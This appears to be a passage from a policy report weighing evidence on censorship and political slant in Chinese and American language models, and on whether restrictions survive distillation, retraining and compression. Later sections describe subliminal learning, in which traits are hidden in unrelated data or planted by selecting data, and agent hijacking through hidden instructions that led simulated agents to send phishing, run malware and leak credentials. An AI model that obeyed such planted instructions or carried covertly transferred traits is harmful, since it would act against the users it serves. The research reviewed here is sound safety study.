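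With only eight models, that difference could easily be due to chance. There are 70 ways to divide eight models into two groups of four, and about a quarter of them produce a difference at least this large.

The result also depends heavily on which American models are included. Gemini 3.5 Flash refused only 20.7 percent of the political requests and GPT-4o refused 60.3 percent, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 refused nearly 90 percent, much like the Chinese models. Leaving out GPT-4o reduced the gap from 18.4 points to 16.8, and leaving out Gemini as well eliminated it, with a difference of −0.9 points.

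These requests were also a poor test of censorship, because most people would want any model to refuse to help with a coup. Pan and Xu's factual questions were a better test, and when asked in Chinese, every Chinese model they tested refused more often than any American one. But they tested only nine models. Neither study is large enough to establish a stable national average, so a few new releases could change the result.

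### Chinese or English?

The effect of language is less consistent. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (Ko, 2026) asked 17 models ten questions about Taiwan in English and in the traditional Chinese script that Taiwan uses. The questions included whether Taiwan is a country and who governs it. An answer passed if it recognised Taiwan's sovereignty and self-government and avoided phrases that Beijing uses to claim the island. Refusals and answers that called Taiwan a Chinese province both failed, so the scores combine censorship with political slant.

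Ko is a member of Taiwan's legislature, and the standard for passing reflects a position on sovereignty that many governments do not formally share. The scores are most useful for comparing the same model in two languages. DeepSeek Chat had the largest difference, passing five questions in Chinese and one in English. Qwen 2.5 72B and Kimi K2.5 each passed one fewer question in English, while MiniMax M2, also Chinese, passed one more. Qwen3 Max and DeepSeek R1 failed every question in both languages.

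Ko suggests that Chinese developers may have trained their models to promote Beijing's views to English speakers, but acknowledges that this is speculative. The evidence is too thin to support that conclusion. Only DeepSeek Chat's result was statistically significant, and it depends on four questions. Ko's test gives a 4.6 percent probability of a difference that large arising by chance, but an exact calculation, which suits such small numbers better, gives 12.5 percent.

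Other studies differ on which language produces more refusals. Pan and Xu found more in Chinese. In *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026), Yang, Liu and colleagues tested nine models that can interpret images and found slightly fewer refusals in Chinese (3.4 percent) than in English (4.9 percent). The form of the question made a much bigger difference. The models refused 25 percent of the time when a question named a sensitive subject in words, but only 1.4 percent when they were shown a picture of it and asked to describe it.

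Liu and colleagues found that language can also change how a model avoids helping. When they repeated their experiment in Chinese, the gap between the Chinese models' refusal rates for China and for foreign countries fell from about 62 points to about 18. But partial or evasive answers rose from 2 percent of these models' political responses in English to 23 percent in Chinese. Counting those answers as failures to help raised the gap in Chinese to 32 points, still well below the English figure. The effect of collective action was almost the same in both languages.

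The topics a model refuses may also depend on the language of the prompt. According to *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025), DeepSeek refused English prompts more often when they concerned free speech and liberalism in China, and Chinese prompts more often when they concerned the persecution of intellectuals and suffering under communist rule. An American agency that tested a model only in English could therefore miss refusals that Chinese-speaking users would encounter.

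### How much Chinese models differ

The averages in these studies don't show the large differences between companies. The table shows the results of Liu and colleagues' English experiment for each Chinese model, with the four American models combined for comparison.

| Model | Refused, set in China | Refused, set abroad | Extra refusals for organising others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao (ByteDance) | 98.6% | 61.1% | 49 points |
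| DeepSeek | 90.3% | 11.1% | −2 points |
| Kimi K2.6 (Moonshot) | 84.7% | 11.1% | 19 points |
| Qwen3.8 Max (Alibaba) | 70.8% | 12.5% | 42 points |
| Four American models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 14.5 points |

All four Chinese models treated China differently from other countries, which is the study's most consistent finding. They varied much more in their sensitivity to collective action. DeepSeek refused requests about China whether or not they involved organising people, while Doubao and Qwen were far more likely to refuse those that did. Doubao also refused most political requests about foreign countries, so it seems cautious about politics in general and especially about China.

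Newer models from other developers vary even more. Quelle, Bright and colleagues (2026), in *InfoOps Bench*, asked models to write social media posts based on 50 uncontroversial political facts (e.g. France hosted the 2024 Olympics) and 50 factually grounded statements critical of China (e.g. its army violently suppressed the Tiananmen Square protests). They made each request in four ways, always in English, and counted how often the model wrote a post that kept the claim.

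DeepSeek V4 Flash did so for 96 percent of the ordinary requests but only 18 percent of those critical of China, a drop of 78 points. Kimi K3 dropped by 64 points and DeepSeek V4 Pro by 55. Zhipu's GLM 5.2 dropped by only 7 points, from 99 to 92 percent, which is less than the 14 to 18 points for OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models.

GLM was open, but it also promoted 76 percent of the claims that the researchers had taken from Russian, Chinese and Iranian information operations, while Kimi K3 promoted only 25 percent. Quelle and colleagues think censorship accounts for part of the resistance they measured in Kimi and DeepSeek, so a low score for spreading propaganda does not always mean the model recognised it as propaganda.

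A filter run by Kimi K3's provider, Moonshot, blocked 55 of the 200 requests critical of China before the model could answer. Kimi wrote the post for only about a third of the remaining requests, so the filter explains only part of the drop.

An earlier Kimi model shows the same problem in a setting with no obvious connection to politics. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) reports that Kimi K2.6 refused 20 questions as "high risk" through Moonshot's own programming interface, but answered all 20 when the researchers used an intermediary. A test of the hosted service may therefore not predict how the model will respond when a company uses it another way.

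A model's behaviour can also change between versions. Yang and colleagues tested four generations of Alibaba's Qwen image models and found that the refusal rate fell from 9.0 percent in the oldest to 2.0 percent in the third, then rose to 4.6 percent in the newest. The newer models more often answered with the government's version of events, so fewer refusals did not necessarily mean less censorship.

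These differences weaken the case for using a developer's nationality as a measure of censorship. A rule that excluded all Chinese models for refusing to discuss Chinese politics would treat GLM 5.2 like DeepSeek V4 Flash, although they behaved very differently on the same requests. It also would not exclude models developed elsewhere that have similar problems. On Ko's Taiwan questions, Grok 3, from the American company xAI, scored five in Chinese and six in English, the same as MiniMax M2. The French model Mistral Large 3 scored lower than both. An agency that cares about this behaviour could test the model it plans to use, in the languages its staff and users speak.

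Supporters of a nationality rule could reply that Zhipu must follow the same law as DeepSeek, so the Chinese government could demand stricter censorship in the next GLM. That is a reasonable concern for a customer who expects to keep installing updates, but it matters less to a company that keeps using weights it has already tested. The refusal rates of today's models also provide little evidence for this concern, which is about what Beijing might require in future.

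## When models do answer, do their views follow their country of origin?

Slanted answers are harder to spot than refusals, so users are less likely to know to look elsewhere. On questions about China, Chinese-developed models tend to give answers more favourable to the Chinese government than American and European models do. But the language of the question can matter as much as the developer's country. American models also become more favourable to the Chinese government when people ask in Chinese. One likely reason is that their training data includes a lot of text that the Chinese state wrote or selected.

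### How models describe political figures

In *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026) asked 19 models about 3,991 politicians, activists, judges and other people of political interest. Models' answers to direct questions about their political opinions often change with the wording, so the researchers used an indirect method. They first asked a model to describe a person. Then, in a new conversation, they showed the same model the description and asked it to rate how the description portrayed the person, on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive. They did this in each of the six official UN languages that the model supported.

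To find patterns among so many people, the researchers had GPT-4 label each person with political positions, such as support for human rights or opposition to the European Union. They then averaged the scores for each of 61 labels.

The models' descriptions of people varied with the developer's region. Western models were relatively favourable to people associated with human rights, equality and minority groups, while the four Chinese models were especially critical of people with anti-China labels. The most obvious regional gap, however, was between the two models from Arab countries and all the others.

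The models' answers also varied with the language of the question. On average, they described people with pro-China labels more favourably when asked in Chinese. A single scale running from progressive pluralism to conservative nationalism accounted for 54.7 percent of the variation in scores, and answers in English, French and Spanish mostly fell on the progressive side.

The study also compares Chinese models answering in Chinese with American models answering in English. The American group gave much better scores to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, while the Chinese group gave much better scores to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. The comparison is realistic about what users in the two countries might read, but the groups differ in both developer and language, so it can't show how much of the gap comes from each.

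Models from the same country also differed. Among the American models, Google's Gemini favoured people associated with inclusion and sustainability, while xAI's Grok favoured those associated with national sovereignty and economic self-reliance. Among the Chinese models, Alibaba's Qwen favoured people associated with sustainability and disadvantaged groups, while Baidu's model favoured those associated with central planning. These two models were also on opposite sides of the Chinese group in how they treated supporters of the West and supporters of China and Russia. Buyl and colleagues suggest that Baidu designs its model for the Chinese market and Alibaba for an international one. If so, a model's intended market would be a better guide to its views than its developer's country.

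Each model rated its own descriptions, so a score reflects both what the model wrote and how it judges praise and criticism. The researchers collected the answers in late 2024 from models that developers have since replaced. They did not try to identify what caused the differences.

American models have geopolitical preferences of their own. In *Geopolitical alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked four models to score two technical policies from 0 to 100: a shared customs platform and a shared system for reporting cyberattacks. Only the government supporting each policy changed. In half the experiment, the models also had to justify their scores briefly.

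| Model | US support, score only | China support, score only | US support, with reasons | China support, with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.5 | 66.6 | 82.2 | 70.2 |
| Claude Sonnet | 72.0 | 54.5 | 72.0 | 53.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85.0 | 49.9 | 85.0 | 69.2 |
| DeepSeek | 85.2 | 84.8 | 74.8 | 61.5 |

All three American models rated a policy lower when China supported it. DeepSeek did so only when it had to give reasons. Its penalty was then about 13 points, slightly larger than GPT-5's, and its reasons included worries about data sharing and trust. One would not expect this from a Chinese model. The experiment was small, with two policies and ten runs per combination, but a much larger one, *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026), also found national biases that did not follow the developer's country. It tested 12 American and 12 Chinese models on requests to gain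 power or take it from others. Both groups were more willing to help people take power from Americans than to help Americans take it.

### Answers that leave things out

DeepSeek's R1 model writes out its reasoning before its final answer, and users can read both. In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) compared the two to look for material that appears in the reasoning but is missing from the answer. They asked R1, in Chinese, to comment on each of 646 topics from China Digital Times, which archives articles that Chinese censors have suppressed.

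R1 returned an error or an empty reply for 12 topics (1.9 percent). For another 72 (11.1 percent), its reasoning addressed the topic but its final answer contained none of the question's key words. These omissions were most common on courts and policing, politics, and history. None occurred on environmental or technological topics, or on the 20 comparison topics, which included global warming and the US Capitol riot.

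The researchers also gave R1's reasoning to V3, R1's base model, and treated V3's answer as what R1 would have written without interference. V3 often used words such as "objective", "government" and "transparency" where R1 did not. R1 more often used "innovation" and "enhance", which are common in the People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper. This evidence is less convincing, because two models will choose different words for many reasons, and "innovation" is common in corporate writing everywhere.

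The missing key words are better evidence that R1 avoids some subjects while appearing to answer. But none of the comparison topics concerned China, so the test can't show whether R1 also avoids the question on harmless Chinese topics. Qiu and colleagues also tested no models from other countries, and their results may not apply to every copy of R1. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) put 100 sensitive questions about China to R1 and a comparison group of mostly Western models. R1's answers differed clearly from the group's, but the answers from a copy hosted by Amazon did not.

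### From refusing to reframing

In an August 2026 study of models that interpret images, Yang and colleagues looked for answers that repeat the Chinese government's version of events. They tested seven Chinese models and two others, Pixtral from the French company Mistral and Llama 3.2 from Meta. The models described 200 photographs on subjects such as Tibet, Taiwan and the 2019 Hong Kong protests, in both Chinese and English. In further tests, the researchers altered some images or asked about a subject by name without showing a picture.

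Claude Opus 4.7 then read all 21,708 responses and marked those that advanced the official narrative. One described a column of tanks on Chang'an Avenue in Beijing as a military parade. Another called a detention facility a vocational training centre. A program that searches for refusals would miss answers like these, because they appear to do what the user asked.

The Chinese models gave such responses 18.7 percent of the time in Chinese and 7.1 percent in English. For the two Western models, the figures were 6.4 and 1.6 percent. A Western model answering in Chinese was almost as likely to repeat the official line as a Chinese model answering in English. All nine models repeated it more often in Chinese.

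The size of the gap between Chinese and Western models depends on who judges the answers. The Chinese models' overall rate was 3.2 times as high as the Western models' when Claude labeled the answers. It was 1.6 times as high when GPT-5.5 judged the same answers, and also when three human experts checked a sample of 200. The difference between the two groups was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple tests, which is unsurprising with only two Western models. The experts often disagreed about what counted as the official line. Both AI judges missed more than half of the answers that most of the experts flagged, so the true rates are probably higher.

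The gap was about 12 percentage points on sensitive subjects and about 3 on harmless ones, so politics probably contributes to it. The gap in refusals that Pan and Xu measured was also much larger on sensitive subjects.

The study's evidence of a shift over time from refusing to reframing comes only from Alibaba's models, though its title suggests that the shift applies to Chinese models in general. Across four generations of Qwen, the share of answers that followed the official narrative rose from 4.8 percent to 7.2, 21.4 and then 33.0 percent, while refusals roughly halved. The versions differed in size, and the newest had a different design, so a deliberate change in content rules is only one possible explanation. Four versions are also too few to establish a trend statistically.

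### State media in the training data

These studies mostly treat the developer's country as a possible source of slant. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, Nature, 2026) identifies another source, the web text used for pretraining, which can affect developers anywhere. State media are usually free to read, while many independent newspapers charge for access or try to keep AI companies out, so a government that controls its press can end up supplying a lot of the available text about itself.

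The researchers started with about 530,000 Chinese newspaper articles that followed scripts from the central government and about 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. They then searched CulturaX, a public training dataset made from web pages, for documents that shared long passages with these articles. They found 3.1 million, which is 1.64 percent of the dataset's Chinese-language documents and about 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular Chinese leaders or political institutions, the share with matching passages ranged from 3 to 24 percent.

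Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites. Other websites had copied the rest, so a developer that blocked state media sites would still collect most of this material.

OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their training data, so the researchers looked for indirect signs that it included the same text. They gave five of the companies' models the first half of 20-word phrases typical of Chinese state media. The models completed between 3 and almost 10 percent of the phrases nearly word for word, at least as often as they completed common phrases from the rest of the Chinese web. This strongly suggests that the models had seen the phrases in training.

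To test whether training on state media changes a model's answers, Waight and colleagues took Llama 2, an American model originally trained on very little Chinese text, and trained copies of it on three kinds of Chinese text: scripted news, other state-controlled news on similar subjects, and general web pages. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original's almost 80 percent of the time. The other two kinds of text had a weaker effect in the same direction. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered that it is, while the version trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China is a democracy.

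This is the study's best evidence of cause and effect, because the researchers changed the training text and measured the result. But the experiment probably exaggerates the effect on a commercial model. The researchers trained Llama on the state media last, and later text tends to have more influence. A commercial developer would mix state media in with the rest of the training text.

In the next experiment, researchers asked commercial models the same questions in Chinese and English. Nine research assistants compared pairs of GPT-3.5's answers after translation, without knowing each answer's original language. They judged the answer originally in Chinese to be more favourable to China 75.3 percent of the time. For questions about other countries, the figure was 52.8 percent, close to chance. With AI judges, the figure for questions about China was 84.0 percent for GPT-4o and 88.2 percent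 for Claude Opus. The researchers also found the pattern with questions that real people had asked online.

So models developed outside China are affected, at least when people use them in Chinese. It is less certain how much of the effect comes from state media. Chinese writers may be more positive about their own country for reasons unrelated to propaganda, and a model would learn from them too. Waight and colleagues partly answer this objection by comparing 37 countries whose main language is spoken mostly within their borders. The less press freedom a country had, the more its language tended to produce favourable answers about its government, compared with English. This is only a correlation, but ordinary national pride would not obviously follow press freedom so closely.

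Newer models show the same difference between languages. *Model Audit*, an online follow-up to the paper, tested nine of them, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3. All nine gave more favourable answers about Chinese leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English.

The problem could be worse in languages with less text online. According to *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), state media make up as much as 17.8 percent of the web data in Uyghur, which many people in Xinjiang speak. State media can also reach users when a model searches the web, whatever it learned in training. *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (2026) examined citations to national news outlets by seven AI systems. State-controlled media received 16.7 percent of those citations when the question was in the country's own language and 6.0 percent when it was in English.

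### How much the developer's country adds

If developers all train their models partly on the same web data, differences between the models may come from what the developers do afterwards. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, tested this by comparing seven open-weight models before and after post-training. They gave the models descriptions of disputes between two countries, such as one shooting down the other's aircraft, and asked which country had acted more justifiably. They then swapped the countries' names to check whether a model favoured one country regardless of what it had done.

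Before post-training, six of the seven models showed little preference for or against China. Afterwards, all three Western models had moved against China, and three of the four Chinese models had moved towards it. The fourth, Yi from 01.AI, had moved slightly against it. Only Qwen 2.5 ended up clearly favouring China, at odds of about 18 to 1. Baichuan's and Zhipu's models ended up close to neutral.

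Even Qwen's result depends on the method. The 18 to 1 figure comes from the probabilities the model assigned to each option when it had to answer immediately. When Bladon and Bent let it write out its reasoning first, it chose China barely more often than the other country. Their test also used small models and left out Taiwan, Tiananmen and Xinjiang, where a Chinese developer would have the most reason to intervene.

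The title of Bladon and Bent's paper overstates its conflict with Waight and colleagues. The Llama experiment shows that pretraining text can slant a model, and Bladon and Bent show that a preference can also appear or grow during post-training, though they could not tell whether developers intended it. Either way, a Chinese developer has more control over post-training than over what the web contains, so its nationality is most likely to matter there.

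Country of origin appears to matter a great deal for DeepSeek. In the Nature paper, R1's answers were more favourable to China than GPT-4o's on 99 percent of the questions, in both Chinese and English. *Cross-Model Audit*, another part of the online follow-up, ranks models by comparing their answers in pairs. DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most favourable to China in both languages, with about 40 times the odds of the average model. Its English answers already described China's political system as "whole-process people's democracy", so switching to Chinese made relatively little difference, and a test that compared only the two languages would have missed most of its slant.

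That comparison included no other Chinese developer, so it can't support a rule for all Chinese models. The image study covers more Chinese companies, but the gap between Chinese and Western models was smaller and less certain than the gap between languages. A model's origin and the language used may also interact. In *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (2026), DeepSeek's moral judgements differed most from those of four Western models when the questions were in Mandarin and concerned matters such as corruption.

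The evidence suggests that a Chinese model is more likely than an American one to give the Chinese government's version when both are asked the same question about Chinese politics in the same language. The developer's country is much less useful for predicting how strong the slant will be, and it is a poor guide to a model's views on anything else. An agency that replaced DeepSeek with Claude would probably get less slanted answers about China, but it would still need to check Claude's answers in Chinese.

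## Do the restrictions survive downloading, fine-tuning and distillation?

Restrictions trained into a model's weights survive a download, because every copy has the same weights. They are much less likely to survive further training, and a model distilled from a Chinese one may pick up few of its refusals. This is a problem for any origin rule that covers derivative models, because such rules are based on the assumption that derivatives inherit the behaviour in question.

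### What a download leaves behind

A download doesn't include any filter that runs on the provider's servers. *R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) tested QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, on 10,030 questions about subjects that are sensitive in China. The downloaded model clearly refused only 13, mostly about the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. Alibaba's own chat site was much stricter with the same model. The researchers report no count for the site and could not see how it worked, but a filter on Alibaba's servers is the most likely explanation.

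DeepSeek's programming interface seems to depend less on filters. Of the 646 topics that Qiu and colleagues tested, the server blocked only four with an error message, so most of the avoidance they found probably came from the model itself. The researchers warn of "censorship leakage", meaning that developers who build on the free weights may pass these restrictions on to their own users without knowing it.

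Liu and colleagues found that open-weight models, too, refused more requests about China than about other countries. This is consistent with restrictions trained into the weights, but their experiment could not distinguish refusals caused by the weights from those caused by the provider's software.

### What R1 censors when it runs locally

To study R1, Naseh and colleagues needed questions that other models answer. An existing collection of 1,156 prompts about China was of little use, because OpenAI's o3-mini-high also refused about 83 percent of them. Many of the prompts asked for something harmful. The researchers gathered new questions from Reddit, Twitter and GPT-4o on subjects that Chinese censors had suppressed, and dropped those that any of three American models flagged as unsafe. They kept the 10,030 English questions that R1 would not properly answer, and later gave the same questions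 to QwQ.

When given these questions, R1 skipped its usual written reasoning and gave a stock answer favourable to China in 97.3 percent of cases. When asked about the background to Taiwan's independence movement, for example, it replied that Taiwan has been part of China since ancient times. It rarely refused outright.

Because the researchers chose the questions that R1 failed on, the collection can't show how often R1 fails. A separate set of 30 questions on each of 96 sensitive subjects gives a better idea. R1 censored its answers to all 30 questions on 66 of the subjects. It was somewhat more open about the Dalai Lama and the Great Leap Forward, censoring 77 and 67 percent of its answers.

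Censorship also varied by language and task. When the researchers translated the 10,030 questions, R1 censored nearly all of them in Chinese, 81 percent in Korean and 61 percent in Farsi. They found no censorship when R1 summarised or translated articles that Chinese censors had deleted. A company that uses R1 only to summarise documents might never notice the restrictions.

In *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models*, however, Amazon's copy of R1 answered much as Western models did. The hosts' settings or the choice of questions could explain the conflict. Either way, a buyer can't predict exactly how a particular copy will behave from the model's name.

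### What passed to R1's smaller descendants

DeepSeek also released six smaller models trained on about 800,000 examples from R1. Four started from Alibaba's Qwen weights and two from Meta's Llama, so the Llama versions combine an American base model with a Chinese teacher. According to Naseh and colleagues, the six models censored between 0.15 and 0.30 percent of the questions that R1 had censored.

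R1's base model, V3, censored 13.4 percent. These comparisons somewhat exaggerate the differences, because the researchers chose the questions for R1's failures, not the other models'. Even so, R1 seems to have acquired many of its restrictions after V3 and passed very few on.

*Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) reports a very different result for the larger Llama version, which has 70 billion weights. The researchers had the model list subjects it might refuse, then tested each with six requests and counted a subject as forbidden if the model failed to help with at least half. The distilled model refused on every group of subjects that the researchers classed as sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party, including Taiwan, human rights and the Chinese political system. The original Llama 3.3 refused on none. The distilled model also used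 R1's stock sentence, "I am sorry, I cannot answer that question", so it almost certainly learned to refuse from R1's examples.

The two studies measured different things. A search for forbidden subjects will find refusals that are rare in ordinary use, and requests for help differ from factual questions. But Naseh and colleagues asked thousands of questions about the same subjects, so these differences can't easily explain the whole gap. Each team's exact prompt format may also have mattered.

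A few examples can be enough to pass on a restriction. Naseh and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on 1,000 reasoning examples and added a few of R1's stock answers about Taiwan. With 30 added, the model censored 95.5 percent of 200 new questions about Taiwan. With ten, it censored 82 percent, and with ten identical refusals, it censored 98.5 percent. The restriction also spread to other sensitive subjects, while scores on mathematics and science tests changed little. The base model was Chinese, so an American one might have needed more examples.

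This experiment may explain why DeepSeek's distilled models inherited so little in the first test. If most of the 800,000 examples were about subjects such as mathematics and programming, few would have shown R1's restrictions. A developer who distils a Chinese model can therefore reduce the risk by checking the examples for political subjects, which is much easier than checking the teacher model.

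### Attempts to retrain R1

Two American companies have tried to remove the restrictions from R1 itself. Perplexity, which runs an AI search service, identified about 300 censored subjects and retrained R1 with 40,000 prompts about them in several languages. According to the model card for the retrained model, *R1 1776*, the company then tested it on more than 1,000 examples, and human annotators and AI judges rated how likely it was to evade a question or sanitise the answer. Perplexity also reported that the new model matched R1 in mathematics and reasoning.

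A company's own test of its product is limited evidence, but Naseh and colleagues confirmed the main result. R1 1776 gave none of the usual refusals or stock answers to their 10,030 questions.

They had more doubts about R1 1776's accuracy. On 600 of the questions, they compared its answers with those they got from the original R1 by bypassing its restrictions. OpenAI's o3 judged the original R1's answer more accurate 62.5 percent of the time, and GPT-4.1 58.2 percent. In one answer, R1 1776 wrongly described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader in 1989 and a co-author of Charter 08, a pro-democracy manifesto. AI judges also make mistakes about people like Qin, but the comparison suggests that retraining may have replaced some refusals with false statements.

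Rager and colleagues found another weakness in a 70-billion-weight version of Perplexity's model. At full precision, it answered questions about Chinese politics. But when they compressed it by storing each weight with less precision to save memory, it refused questions on ten groups of sensitive subjects. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the company's live service had been running the compressed version, although the company had tested the uncompressed one. Perplexity fixed the problem by 8 April 2025, which may be why Naseh and colleagues found no refusals when they used its service.

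One possible explanation is that retraining changed the weights only slightly, and rounding them undid part of the change. If so, the restrictions were still latent in the retrained model. This matters because people often run compressed copies, and Hugging Face lists 12 compressed versions of R1 1776. Anyone checking whether the restrictions are gone has to test the copy that will run.

The other retrained version is Microsoft's *MAI-DS-R1*. Microsoft retrained R1 on about 350,000 examples in several languages on subjects where people had reported bias, along with 110,000 safety examples. It reported that the new model answered most of the questions that R1 had blocked, so some restrictions remained. Microsoft disclosed that R1 had generated the reasoning and answers for both sets of examples. Microsoft therefore weakened R1's restrictions using R1's own output, presumably because R1 can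 generate much more information about these subjects than it normally gives users.

The retrained model may now have few users. OpenRouter's *MAI DS R1* page shows that no provider on that marketplace for hosted models has served it since 12 December 2025. DeepSeek has moved on to V4, which has its own restrictions. Retraining removes restrictions only from the release being retrained, so an American company that wants an unrestricted version of each new DeepSeek model has to repeat the work.

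### Traits hidden in unrelated data

A teacher model can pass on its traits through text that has nothing to do with them, so checking examples for political content would not be enough. Researchers call this *subliminal learning*. Alex Cloud and colleagues first reported it in 2025.

Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the basic experiment. They told a teacher model that it loved a particular animal and had it continue lists of random numbers. After removing everything except properly formatted numbers, they fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on 10,000 of the lists. They fine-tuned a control copy on numbers from a teacher that hadn't been given the instruction. For several animals, the student named the teacher's favourite much more often than the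 control did.

Preferences for politicians passed on more strongly than preferences for animals. After training on numbers from a teacher model that favoured Donald Trump, a Qwen model named him in about 78 percent of its answers, compared with 0.06 percent for the control. The effect was smaller in Google's Gemma and almost absent in Mistral's Ministral.

Cloud and colleagues' explanation depends on the teacher and student starting from the same weights. Giving the teacher a trait is like moving its weights slightly in one direction. When the student learns to imitate the teacher's outputs on any subject, its weights tend to move in a similar direction, which brings it closer to the trait. Imitating the same outputs need not have this effect on a model that started from different weights. Consistent with this, Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models that started from different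 random weights.

Later studies mostly support this. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues report in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) that preferences for cats, dogs and tigers did not transfer between Qwen and the American model OLMo in either direction. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) found some transfer between different models, but much less than within one model.

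Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) measured the difference in more detail in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. They repeated the numbers experiment thousands of times with small models, varying what the teacher and student had in common. The table shows how many students were more likely than any control student to name the teacher's favourite animal, and how much that probability typically rose for those students.

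| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different designs (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

Shared weights are therefore not necessary for transfer, but they make a large difference. Tang and colleagues got their strongest results between different Pythia models after long training that also damaged the student's general language ability. A commercial developer would probably see even less transfer.

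Researchers also disagree about how robust the effect is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found it only when they trained a small set of weights added to the model, a common and cheaper method, and not when they trained all of the model's weights. The effect also depended on the model's standing instructions. One student model named wolves as its favourite animal about 50 percent of the time with the instructions from its training, but 13 percent of the time without them, close to the original model's 9 percent.

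Feng replied in *Subliminal learning happens at every rank* (2026) that the effect can occur whatever the size of the additional set of weights, given the right training speed and enough data. Tang and colleagues also produced the effect while training all of a small model's weights, so the title of Nief and colleagues' paper is too strong. Nief and colleagues' finding about instructions still matters, because a company that adapts a model usually writes its own instructions.

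Some forms of training can pass traits between unrelated models more easily. In another experiment by Tang and colleagues, the student learned from the probability the teacher gave to every possible next word. A preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings. But much of the preference was not very well hidden in those probabilities. In a related test, removing animal names from the comparison between teacher and student eliminated almost all of the transfer from one Pythia model to a larger one.

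Someone can also give a model a trait by selecting its training data. Developers often train models on pairs of answers, one marked as better than the other. Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, gave a teacher an instruction, such as to respond in Spanish, and measured how much the instruction raised the probability of the better answer in each pair relative to the worse one. They kept only the highest-scoring pairs. A student trained on these pairs responded in Spanish, even though the original pairs contained no Spanish and each was only very weakly connected with the trait. This worked across different families of models. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports similar results with flattery and harmful behaviour.

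This method requires someone to select the data with a trait in mind, so it is mainly evidence about deliberate manipulation. A dataset from any country could expose a company to such manipulation.

None of these studies tested whether a model's censorship of Chinese politics passes to a student model through unrelated data. The experiments with politicians come closest, but naming a favourite politician is much simpler than avoiding only certain questions about Tibet. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that students can also pick up traits related to the teacher's, so a test for one particular refusal could miss related changes in the student's behaviour.

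### Models with both American and Chinese ancestors

If American officials are right, Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's best model. K3 would then have learned what those outputs showed, such as ways of solving problems. It would probably have picked up little else, because Moonshot did not have Anthropic's weights and a hosted service normally returns text without the full set of probabilities. Moonshot could also have added political restrictions afterwards with relatively few examples. K3's many refusals on Chinese politics are therefore compatible with training on an American model's outputs. Classifying K3 as partly American because of that training would reveal almost nothing about how it handles those subjects.

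An American model built on Chinese weights is more likely to inherit restrictions. Anysphere built Composer 2 from Kimi, so it started with whatever political behaviour Moonshot had trained into the weights. Further training on programming was unlikely to target the model's answers about Taiwan, though it might have changed them by accident. If Anysphere also trained on text written by another copy of Kimi, the shared weights would make hidden transfer more likely, and removing political subjects from the text might not prevent it. The restrictions may never come up in a coding tool, but they could matter if another company turned the same model into a research assistant.

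Inkling has a lower risk of inheriting Kimi's restrictions because it learned from Kimi's text, not its weights. It would most likely have learned the restrictions only if that text contained examples of them, and later reinforcement learning could have weakened them. Because Kimi's weights are public, a developer could also train a model on Kimi's full output probabilities, which would make the restrictions easier to transfer, but Thinking Machines describes using synthetic examples. Thinking Machines could check by asking Inkling the questions about China that Kimi refuses to answer.

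## Are models developed in China less secure, and is origin the cause?

A company that uses a model only to write code or sort emails may never notice political censorship, but weak security could still harm it. In 2025, US government tests found DeepSeek's models much easier to manipulate than leading American ones. However, most of the American models tested were *closed*, meaning their developers keep the weights private. Newer tests of open-weight models from both countries show no consistent advantage for either.

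### What the government found in DeepSeek's models

The tests come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates AI models for the US government. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency. NIST now calls it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

In September 2025, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4).

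One test measured *agent hijacking*. An agent is a model that can use tools, for instance to read and send email. An attacker tries to hijack it by hiding instructions in something it will read, so that it follows them instead of the user's. Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times more likely to follow the hidden instructions than agents built on leading American models. In CAISI's simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details.

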